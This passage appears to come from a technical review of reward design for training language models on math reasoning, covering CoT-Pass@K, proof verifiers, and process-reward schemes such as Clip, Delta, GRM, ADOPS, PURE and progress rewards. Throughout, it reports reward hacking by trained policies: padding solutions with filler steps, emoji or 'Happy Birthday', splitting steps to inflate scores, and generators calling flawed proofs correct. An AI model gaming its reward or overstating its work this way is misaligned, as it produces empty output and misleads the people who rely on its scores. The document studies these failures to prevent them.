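The two flawed kinds together average −0.46, as the theorem predicts, but training still reinforces the shortcut. If valid reasoning becomes common enough to raise the group's accuracy above 80%, the shortcut scores below average and training starts to remove it. This correction fades on problems that the policy nearly always answers correctly, because all-correct groups produce no update. It never begins if the policy cannot find a valid solution. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, in which a bias from earlier training happens to give the right answer.

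Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Earlier work found that, with enough attempts, a base model solves as many problems as the model trained from it, or more, which suggests that reinforcement learning makes success more frequent without adding new abilities. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's successes are lucky. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

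For a problem with G sampled responses, of which D have both a right answer and a correct chain, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \bigg/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every response with a right answer. If 10 of 100 responses have the right answer and only 2 of those have a correct chain of thought, Pass@10 is 67% but CoT-Pass@10 is 19%.

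Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it with a refined version of GRPO, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter judge checked each chain of thought three times, and they reported separate results for chains that passed at least one, most or all of the checks. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up as K grew on Pass@K, which requires only one correct final answer in K attempts. The trained model stayed ahead at every K on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning behind that answer to be correct. The 2025 exam is the stronger test because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

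The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and a set of AMC problems, because the base model could already solve most of those problems correctly within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions.

The judge could distort these results in either direction. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one flawed chain. Such errors would probably help the base model more, because more of its right answers come from flawed chains, and would make the reported gap too small. A judge biased toward the trained model's style would make the gap too large. Three checks by the same model give limited protection, because the model may miss the same error every time. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and considered the judge reliable, though not infallible.

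### How far the two findings disagree

The data of Ye and colleagues partly support Wen and colleagues. After ordinary GRPO training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of correct test responses, compared with 26.28% in samples from the base model. The two audits may cover different problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But Wen and colleagues predict a drop, and this one happened without any reward for the steps. Filtering the training examples with a process reward model lowered the figure slightly further, to 6%. Even with 1,000 audited responses from each model, a difference that small could be due to chance.

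Data from Wen and colleagues also support Ye and colleagues' concern. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, answer accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with correct reasoning.

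Both sets of results are therefore consistent with outcome rewards removing many flaws but not all of them. The disagreement is over how many remain and whether designers need to reward the steps as well. The answer depends on the problems, since shortcuts work better on some than on others, and probably also on the starting model. In the grade-school experiments by Uesato and colleagues, answer-only reinforcement learning left bad steps in 3.7% of correct solutions when the model had first learned from human-written solutions, compared with 12.4% when it had not. The annotators' ranges for the two figures overlap, however.

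### When the proof is the product

A problem that asks for a proof usually has no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from judging the argument itself. DeepSeek did this for proofs written in ordinary language with DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo, et al., 2025).

The researchers first trained a language model as a verifier. Mathematicians gave each proof in a machine-written set a score s of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic was sound but it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a critical gap. Reinforcement learning trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score s′. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s| if its output used the required format.

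That reward had the same weakness as a final-answer reward, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

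Next, they trained a proof generator against this verifier. The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, because an earlier version had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{self}}\big)$$

Here R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_proof is the verifier's score. R_self is the accuracy of the generator's score for its own proof, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of that self-assessment. If the layout is right and the meta-verifier fully approves the self-assessment, the rewards are as follows.

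| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns more than hiding it. Among responses with the right layout, these weights also ensure that a better proof always earns more than a worse one, whatever the quality of the self-assessments. A proof with minor gaps earns between 0.38 and 0.62. A perfect proof earns at least 0.76, even with a worthless self-assessment, and a failed proof earns at most 0.24.

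As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with errors that were harder to find, so the verifier needed new training labels. To produce them, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used meta-verification to confirm the problems it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a score of 1 if no run found a real problem. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

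The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. These results also depended on a large search at test time, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward.

Later work suggests that rewarding proofs can improve final answers too. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model first on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning. Another model graded each proof from 0 to 7 against a rubric for that problem. Although the model was not trained on answer-only questions, its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with final answers, rose from 57.5% to 67.5% during the reinforcement learning stage.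 Its score on ProofBench, a test of proof writing, rose from 33.3% to 44.9%, though its score on a second proof benchmark barely changed. An evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, but noted that the automatic grader occasionally scored proofs slightly too high.

When a model grades the proofs, ε becomes the chance that the grader accepts a flawed one. Proof assistants such as Lean nearly eliminate this risk by checking every step mechanically, but the model writing the proof must then use a formal language. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) writes proofs in ordinary language, and its results show how strict the grading must then be. One of its three models learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's reward without the self-assessment term. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one above the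 gold-medal cutoff, but its internal verifier and a separate jury of AI models both put the total at about 32. Both gave too much credit on the two problems where the official graders awarded one point each.

Moshkov and colleagues accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two of their models gave it full marks. They also tested this rule on 300 proofs from a development set, using the AI jury's scores as the reference.

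| Judgments that must give full marks | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The search used the strictest acceptance rule because rejecting a correct proof does little harm when the system can keep refining it. The rule still accepted one proof whose central claim is refuted by an explicit counterexample. That proof had received full marks in all 16 judgments, and it also did in eight more from a third model.

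## Step scores that are added up: padding and its repairs

For problems with a final answer, the simplest way to reward the reasoning as well is to add a process reward model's score for each step to the outcome reward. But this rewards the policy for writing more steps, even when the problem doesn't need them.

### Labeling steps by sampling

Math-Shepherd used sampling instead of human annotators to label steps for training a PRM. A language model continues a partial solution several times from the end of a step, and a program checks the answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the resulting label as an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

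*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a yes-or-no version. The team sampled 16 solutions to each training question from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. The same model then continued each solution eight times from the end of each step. A step counted as correct if at least one of its eight completions reached the right answer.

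If a completion succeeds with probability v, the step gets the label "correct" with probability

$$1 - (1 - v)^8$$

The chance that at least one of eight completions reaches the correct answer is 90% when v is 0.25 and 57% when v is 0.1. A positive label therefore means that the solution can still reach the correct answer, which is different from the step being valid. A completion may repair a mistake, so a bad step can count as correct. On a very hard problem all eight completions may fail, so a sound step can count as wrong. *R-PRM* (2025) lists bias, noise and the computation required among the drawbacks of such labels. With ten steps per solution, Gao and colleagues' procedure would need 1,280 completions for one question.

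These labels also can't identify a step that adds nothing. After a sound step, a sentence such as "now we consider the problem carefully" doesn't change the chance of success, so it usually gets the same label as the step before it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates PRMs that predict a step's value for reaching the answer from PRMs that predict whether the step itself is correct. Filler can score well on either kind, because it doesn't lower the chance of reaching the answer and contains no error.

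### Why a sum rewards extra steps

Write s₁ to s_K for the PRM's scores on a solution with K steps, each between 0 and 1. The total reward is

$$R = w \cdot \text{Correct} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose both weights are 1 and the PRM gives 0.9 to any step without an obvious error. A correct solution with three steps scores 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. A wrong solution with 20 filler steps scores 18.

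A smaller weight λ on the step scores only increases the padding needed. With w = 1, the wrong solution outscores the correct one once it has more than 3 + 1/(0.9λ) filler steps, so it needs five at λ = 1 and 115 at λ = 0.01. A filler step can be as short as one word. The ranking condition from the second section requires a shaping term with a limited range, but only the maximum response length limits the sum of step scores.

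A padded solution with the right answer would score higher still, so the policy doesn't have to give up accuracy to pad. But a right answer adds at most w, and the policy may be unable to find it, while every filler step almost certainly adds 0.9. Filler also uses up tokens that a real solution might need. A similar reward led the bicycle to ride in circles. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) derives the general pattern for navigation tasks, where an agent's total naive progress bonus grows in proportion to the number of loops it completes.

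### Single words and emoji

Gao and colleagues tested this reward by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. Each batch had 1,024 questions with eight solutions each. The reward for a right answer was 5, and the step scores had weight 1. They also tried an outcome reward model, which predicts from the whole solution whether its answer is right. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and with sampling.

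| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome reward alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Outcome reward and summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Outcome reward and normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| The same, after five epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |

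After one epoch (one pass through the training questions) with summed step scores, greedy accuracy was less than half its starting value. Responses grew longer and had many more steps, but the steps shrank, eventually to single words and emoji.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15. The response opened with "Understand pattern," "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula," and the PRM scored these headings between 0.96 and 0.98. Much later steps included "Step nothing," which scored 0.13, and an emoji, which scored 0.20. The response's total was 146.42, of which a right answer could have contributed only 5.

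The PRM wrongly gave nearly full scores to headings with no mathematics under them. It correctly gave the later steps low scores, but adding up the scores still rewarded those steps, because even 0.13 is above zero. A more accurate PRM would reduce the first problem but not the second.

The outcome reward model made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this was because training already used the verifier's exact check of the answer.

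Normalizing the scores, as DeepSeekMath did, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. After normalization, a step adds to the total only if it scores above average, so the policy can still gain by writing easy steps that score slightly higher than real ones. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the outcome reward after two epochs but had collapsed by the fifth, so an experiment that stopped after two would not have shown the problem.

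The same exploit appears outside mathematics. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for citing enough reasons for a decision, without penalizing irrelevant ones. The model padded its lists, and its measured score reached 0.940 while an exact score of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

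$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

A good step then earns nothing, and a poor one loses points. Delta uses the difference between neighboring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to s₁ however many steps the solution has, because every score after the first cancels. Designers can also apply Clip first and then take differences of the clipped scores. With η = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the two solutions from the earlier example score as follows.

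| Rule | Correct, 3 steps | Wrong, 20 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 | 18 |
| Clip | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Delta | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

All three repairs rank the correct solution first. However, Clip can also favor shorter solutions, because every step that scores below the threshold lowers the total. At η = 0.9, a correct solution with 12 steps at 0.8 would score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than a wrong one-step solution at 0.9. This matters less in Gao and colleagues' setup, where a right answer is worth 5 and the correct solution would need more than 50 such steps to score below the wrong one.

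They compared these repairs with two common remedies by padding a correct solution to a word problem about baseball cards. A fixed penalty for each step still favored copies padded with lines such as "Step done," because a filler line raises the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the padding repeated the last sentence often enough, because an average rises whenever the added steps score above it. For example, steps at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.80, and adding seven copies of the last step raises the average to 0.87.

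In full training runs, the repairs prevented the collapse. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reached 30.30% greedy accuracy with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% for the outcome reward alone. The best result was a gain of 0.86 points, or 43 more correct answers on a test of 5,000 problems. A difference that small could be due to chance, especially with one reported result per design. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models.

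| Model | Outcome reward alone, greedy | With Clip and Delta, greedy | Change in greedy accuracy | Change in sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58% | 31.44% | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26% | 70.94% | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34% | 76.78% | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14% | 60.54% | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42% | 76.00% | −0.42 | +0.97 |
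| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16% | 83.38% | +0.22 | +1.27 |

Sampled accuracy rose on all six models, by an average of 1.2 points, which is better evidence than any single model's result. Greedy accuracy rose by an average of only 0.4 points, so the step scores seem mainly to have made the policy's random samples more reliable.

### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

Delta's step rewards mostly cancel, leaving the score of the first step. The rewards in potential-based shaping cancel in much the same way, but they leave the potential of the problem itself, which the policy cannot change. Because the policy writes the first step, it can raise Delta's total with an opening that scores higher. If a right answer earns 5, raising that score by 0.2 adds as much reward as four percentage points of accuracy. Delta is therefore not strictly neutral, although in Gao and colleagues' setup the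 first step's score can never lift a wrong answer above a right one.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a bonus for reasoning quality as potential-based shaping, but the bonus remains in each finished response's total score. Two correct answers can therefore have different totals, which the original shaping theorem rules out.

Delta also assigns each difference one step too early to be neutral. Potential-based shaping with minus the PRM's score as the potential would assign s_k − s_{k+1} when the policy writes step k + 1. Delta assigns it to step k, so the reward for a step depends on what the policy writes next. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a wider family of shaping terms that leave the best policies unchanged, provided no step's reward depends on later actions.

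This timing matters because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Gao and colleagues show that under Delta these add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a right answer, for every step except the last. The PRM's scores therefore influence the whole solution, even though only the first one remains in the total. Suppose the policy can write a filler step that scores 0.95 or a real step that scores 0.70. The filler gets more credit unless the real step raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. Delta removes the reward for adding steps, but a policy can still prefer safe, empty steps to useful ones.

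### GRM and ADOPS

Forbes and colleagues adapted two methods that keep the best policies unchanged. In their version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), each step's reward is its score minus the average score in that response:

$$r_k = s_k - \bar{s}$$

These step rewards always add up to zero. If the steps of a response score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7, so the good steps get +0.2 each and the bad one gets −0.6. In the padded example, all the scores are equal, so every step gets 0. The correct solution then totals 1 and the wrong one totals 0.

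Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) compares returns and corrects the step rewards only where necessary. It bases a reference level U on the step rewards obtainable from the same point in a response. If a wrong response would total 1 + U or more, ADOPS lowers its total to slightly below 1 + U. If the step rewards in a right response total less than U, ADOPS raises them to U, so the response totals at least 1 + U with the point for the right answer. For example, if U is 2.7, the padded wrong solution drops from 18 to just under 3.7, and the correct one stays at 3.7.

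ADOPS can keep useful rewards that GRM would remove. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves that some harmless shaping terms do not fit GRM's form. One such term adds the outcome reward a second time, and ADOPS leaves it unchanged. However, ADOPS also preserves differences among wrong responses, whereas GRM gives them all the same total. A policy that often fails could therefore still get more reward under ADOPS by padding its wrong responses.

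Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions from many subjects. Each reasoning step has a label of +1 or −1, and a correct final answer is worth 1. For each question, they checked which responses had the highest total.

| Reward | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
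| Plain sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Of the responses with the highest total, about 30% are wrong under the plain sum and 21% under Delta. Delta still appears to put wrong responses first more often than the plain sum does, but much of this comes from ties. Delta allows only a few different totals, so many more responses tie for first place than under the sum, which spreads them out.

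The scale of the rewards also puts Delta at a disadvantage here. A wrong response with a good first line totals 1, while a right response with a bad first line totals −1 + 1 = 0, because the first label can change the total by 2 and a right answer adds only 1. Gao and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 and gave a right answer a reward of 5, so a wrong response couldn't have outscored a right one this way in their training. Some of the 13.5% may also come from questions for which the collection has no right response.

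GRM's zeros follow from its formula, because step rewards that add up to zero can't change a ranking on any data. Forbes and colleagues also ran the test on stored responses, without training a policy. GRM would have no effect in ordinary GRPO, which uses only the total. It could matter in an algorithm that credits steps separately, but there an unchanged total does not guarantee good updates (see the second section).

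There appear to be no published results from training language models with either method. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of an exploration bonus in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier potential-based corrections did no better than training without a bonus.

### Later training runs

Later work has mostly avoided the plain sum, often by averaging the step scores instead. The average always lies between 0 and 1, so padding can't raise it without limit. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without an averaged step score. With the score, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.2% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.8% to 71.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. However, when given 128 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the larger model solved 16 of 30 problems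 with the averaged score and 19 without it. Ding and colleagues also used early stopping, which may have ended training before any exploit developed.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, measured relative to an average, and its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. Their explanation is that early steps with below-average scores made the rest of the solution less likely too. Subtracting an average can therefore encourage a model to stop early even when the raw scores would encourage it to continue.

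*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both failures with the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It replaced the verifier with a PRM that judges each step and then the whole solution. One reward gave 60% of its weight to the overall verdict and 40% to the share of correct steps, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are correct, the share is 75%, but splitting the three correct steps into 19 raises it to 95%, even though the wrong step remains. Training with this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four rewards compared. Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps. Without a further penalty, the policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

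A reward that doesn't add up step scores can still be exploited if the PRM's scores are wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With one PRM, which scored a response by its last step, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, which used the lowest step score, the policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no error, so it received a reward of 1.0, but accuracy was zero. These runs had no outcome reward, so they show how the PRMs fail when a policy is trained on their scores alone, but not how often this happens in a combined design.

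PRM scores may also be least reliable on the problems where the policy most needs help. *VeriGate* (2026) found that multiplying the step scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions got low scores on OlympiadBench and a harder training set. It therefore uses step scores only when the verifier gives no useful signal.

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven PRMs in training under this restriction. They used the scores only when every rollout in a group was wrong, and gave each step its own score with nothing added from later steps. Plain GRPO averaged 63.0% across six benchmarks. Training with six of the PRMs gave averages between 59.0% and 63.3%, so none of those six clearly helped, and one left the policy slightly below its starting accuracy of 59.2%.

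The seventh PRM, which the paper introduces, estimates whether each step breaks a valid line of reasoning or repairs a broken one. With it, average accuracy across the six benchmarks reached 65.4%. The whole gain over GRPO came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 23.3% for GRPO. On the other five benchmarks, accuracy averaged 70.7%, slightly below GRPO's 70.9%.

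## Step scores credited by the worst step or by progress

Policies pad their solutions when training adds up the step scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main reason process rewards lead to reward hacking. They note that researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually judge each one by its lowest step score, since a single bad step can ruin an argument, whereas training code adds the scores up. The paper's method, PURE, trains the policy on the lowest score too.

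### Scoring a solution by its worst step

If the PRM gives the steps of a solution the scores r₁ to r_n, PURE maximizes the expected value of the lowest one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

Let w be the position of the lowest-scoring step. The credit for step t is then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

This minimum is r_w for every step up to and including w, so those steps all get the same credit. Steps before w share this credit because they led the policy to write the bad step. Later steps get no credit because improving them could not raise the minimum. Padding a solution with extra steps does not increase the reward either, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

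Most training code credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. To avoid rewriting it, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores so that this sum comes out close to the minimum:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is higher for lower scores. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other steps' scores drop to zero. The training runs used T = 0.1.

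One response from their training shows the difference. The problem is to rotate a complex number by 45 degrees around a given point. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry out the calculation. The PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The last column applies the formula with T = 0.1. Both credit columns omit the baseline that the algorithm subtracts.

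| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

The sum makes the planning steps more likely and every calculation step less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. A policy that keeps getting this signal learns to write plans and never solve the problem. PURE makes every step up to the worst one less likely, including the sound planning steps. It therefore acts much like an outcome reward on a failed solution, except that it hardly penalizes the steps after the worst one.

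### Results with and without known answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They computed advantages with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

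With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model, summing the step scores made training collapse at training step 25, even when the verifier also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The runs that used the minimum step score were still stable after 200 training steps. Both sets of runs used the same PRM, which is strong evidence that the sum caused the early collapse.

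There is weaker evidence that step scores work better as rewards than checks against known answers. The table gives average accuracy on all five benchmarks, with and without AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions.

| Starting model | Reward | Five benchmarks | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Outcome only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| | Step scores only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| | Step scores, and known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |
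| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome only | 43.8% | 41.0% |
| | Step scores only | 45.6% | 42.0% |
| | Step scores, and known answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Outcome only | 40.6% | 37.0% |
| | Step scores only | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| | Step scores, and known answers for a tenth of the problems | 43.3% | 40.4% |

The best result, 53.3%, is 5.0 points above training on outcomes alone, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, where the model trained with the combined reward solved 33 of 40 questions and the model trained on outcomes alone solved 24. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best of the checkpoints they saved every 50 steps, which favors lucky scores, especially on a test this small. The other two models give better support for combining the rewards, because their gains over the outcome reward are about 3.5 points even without AMC23.

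Policies trained with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as policies trained without them. This comparison excludes the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter PRM on every rollout. It also excludes the human labels used to train the PRM, which came from MATH problems like those used to train the policies.

### Three exploits and a late collapse

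Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it when step scores were the only reward. Around training step 270 of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, the PRM's reward kept rising while the share of right answers, which the team recorded but did not reward, fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that used step scores alone. With known answers for a tenth of the problems, training stayed about as stable as with the outcome reward.

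Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits, each with a different cause. In one, the policy plans without solving the problem because the step scores are summed, as in the complex-number example.

Another policy learned to write its whole response as a single step. The cause was the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to see whether a response did better than its group. An early version subtracted the group's average reward per step from each step. Suppose every response in a group totals 0.6 and most have six steps, so the average is 0.1 per step. A six-step response has 0.1 subtracted six times and ends at 0, while a one-step response has it subtracted once and ends at 0.5. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline for each token that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

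In the third exploit, the policy stopped doing mathematics and output "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step from left to right, without access to what follows. A polite phrase contains no error, so it gets a high score, and when it is the only step, that score is also the minimum. This was the failure at step 270. Cheng and colleagues consider it unavoidable with this kind of PRM and rely on known answers to prevent it. They suggest that a PRM that writes out its evaluation might do better, but did not test one.

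A run that started from Qwen2.5-7B and doubled the weight of the step scores collapsed in a different way, even though its answers were checked against known ones. Until training step 360, long and repetitive responses were always wrong, so the verifier gave them no reward. From step 361, some had the right answer, and the verifier rewarded them because it checks only the answer. The PRM's training data contained no such repetition. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

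Cheng and colleagues blame the collapse on the many rewards that repetitive responses were then receiving. They tried giving no reward to correct answers with heavy repetition, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. Their explanation is plausible, but the repetition and the collapse came only a few updates apart, so both could have had an earlier cause, such as the doubled step scores.

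### How much of a rising score is style

In the AIME runs by Tiwari and colleagues, the only reward was a PRM's score, which rose while accuracy stayed near zero. With the Qwen team's PRM, which scored each response by its lowest-scoring step, the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps, writing vacuous one-sentence replies similar to "Happy Birthday."

Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether style affected the scores given by the other PRM, from the company Skywork. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The policy's average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and the rewording lowered it to 0.472. This drop of 0.169 is 43% of the rise, so that share appears to come from wording alone.

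The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems barely changed. The policy may have learned to write more elaborate solutions that were still wrong. The runs show that a PRM's score can rise without any gain in accuracy. But the problems were far too hard for the model, so the runs can't show how much accuracy a policy would lose on problems it can often solve.

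### Paying for progress

PURE still uses the PRM to score whether each step is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that training should instead reward a step for raising the chance of a correct final answer. A trivial or even incorrect step can help the policy reach the solution, and a correct step may not help.

Let Q_h be the chance that a language model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step h. The progress of step h is the change in that chance:

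$$A_h = Q_h - Q_{h-1}$$

Filler leaves the chance unchanged and earns nothing. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover and write as μ, and credit each step of the policy π with

$$Q_h^{\pi} + \alpha \, A_h^{\mu}$$

The first part comes from the ordinary outcome reward, and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy because training on outcomes already favors steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. Adding the policy's progress would only make the same update larger. Singh and colleagues estimated progress from the policy's own continuations, which may be why they gained so little for the same number of updates.

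The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises a model's chance of success from 10% to 30%. A prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right has a 1 − (1 − Q)^K chance of success, where Q is the model's chance on a single attempt.

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
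| 4 | 34% | 76% | 0.42 |
| 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.03 |

The step's effect on the prover's success is clearer with four attempts than with one. With 32, the prover succeeds almost regardless of the step, so its success rate barely separates good steps from bad ones. A very weak prover doesn't separate them either, because it fails whichever step it continues from.

Rewarding the strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, is worse because a policy that restates the question leaves the chance close to 100% and gets nearly the full reward. When Setlur and colleagues tried this, they got policies that only rephrased the question.

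Progress resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a whole response, the progress terms add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance at the start, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one. But the update credits each step only with its own progress. The guarantee for that kind of credit holds only if the potential is the policy's own chance of success, and Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a different model's chance instead.

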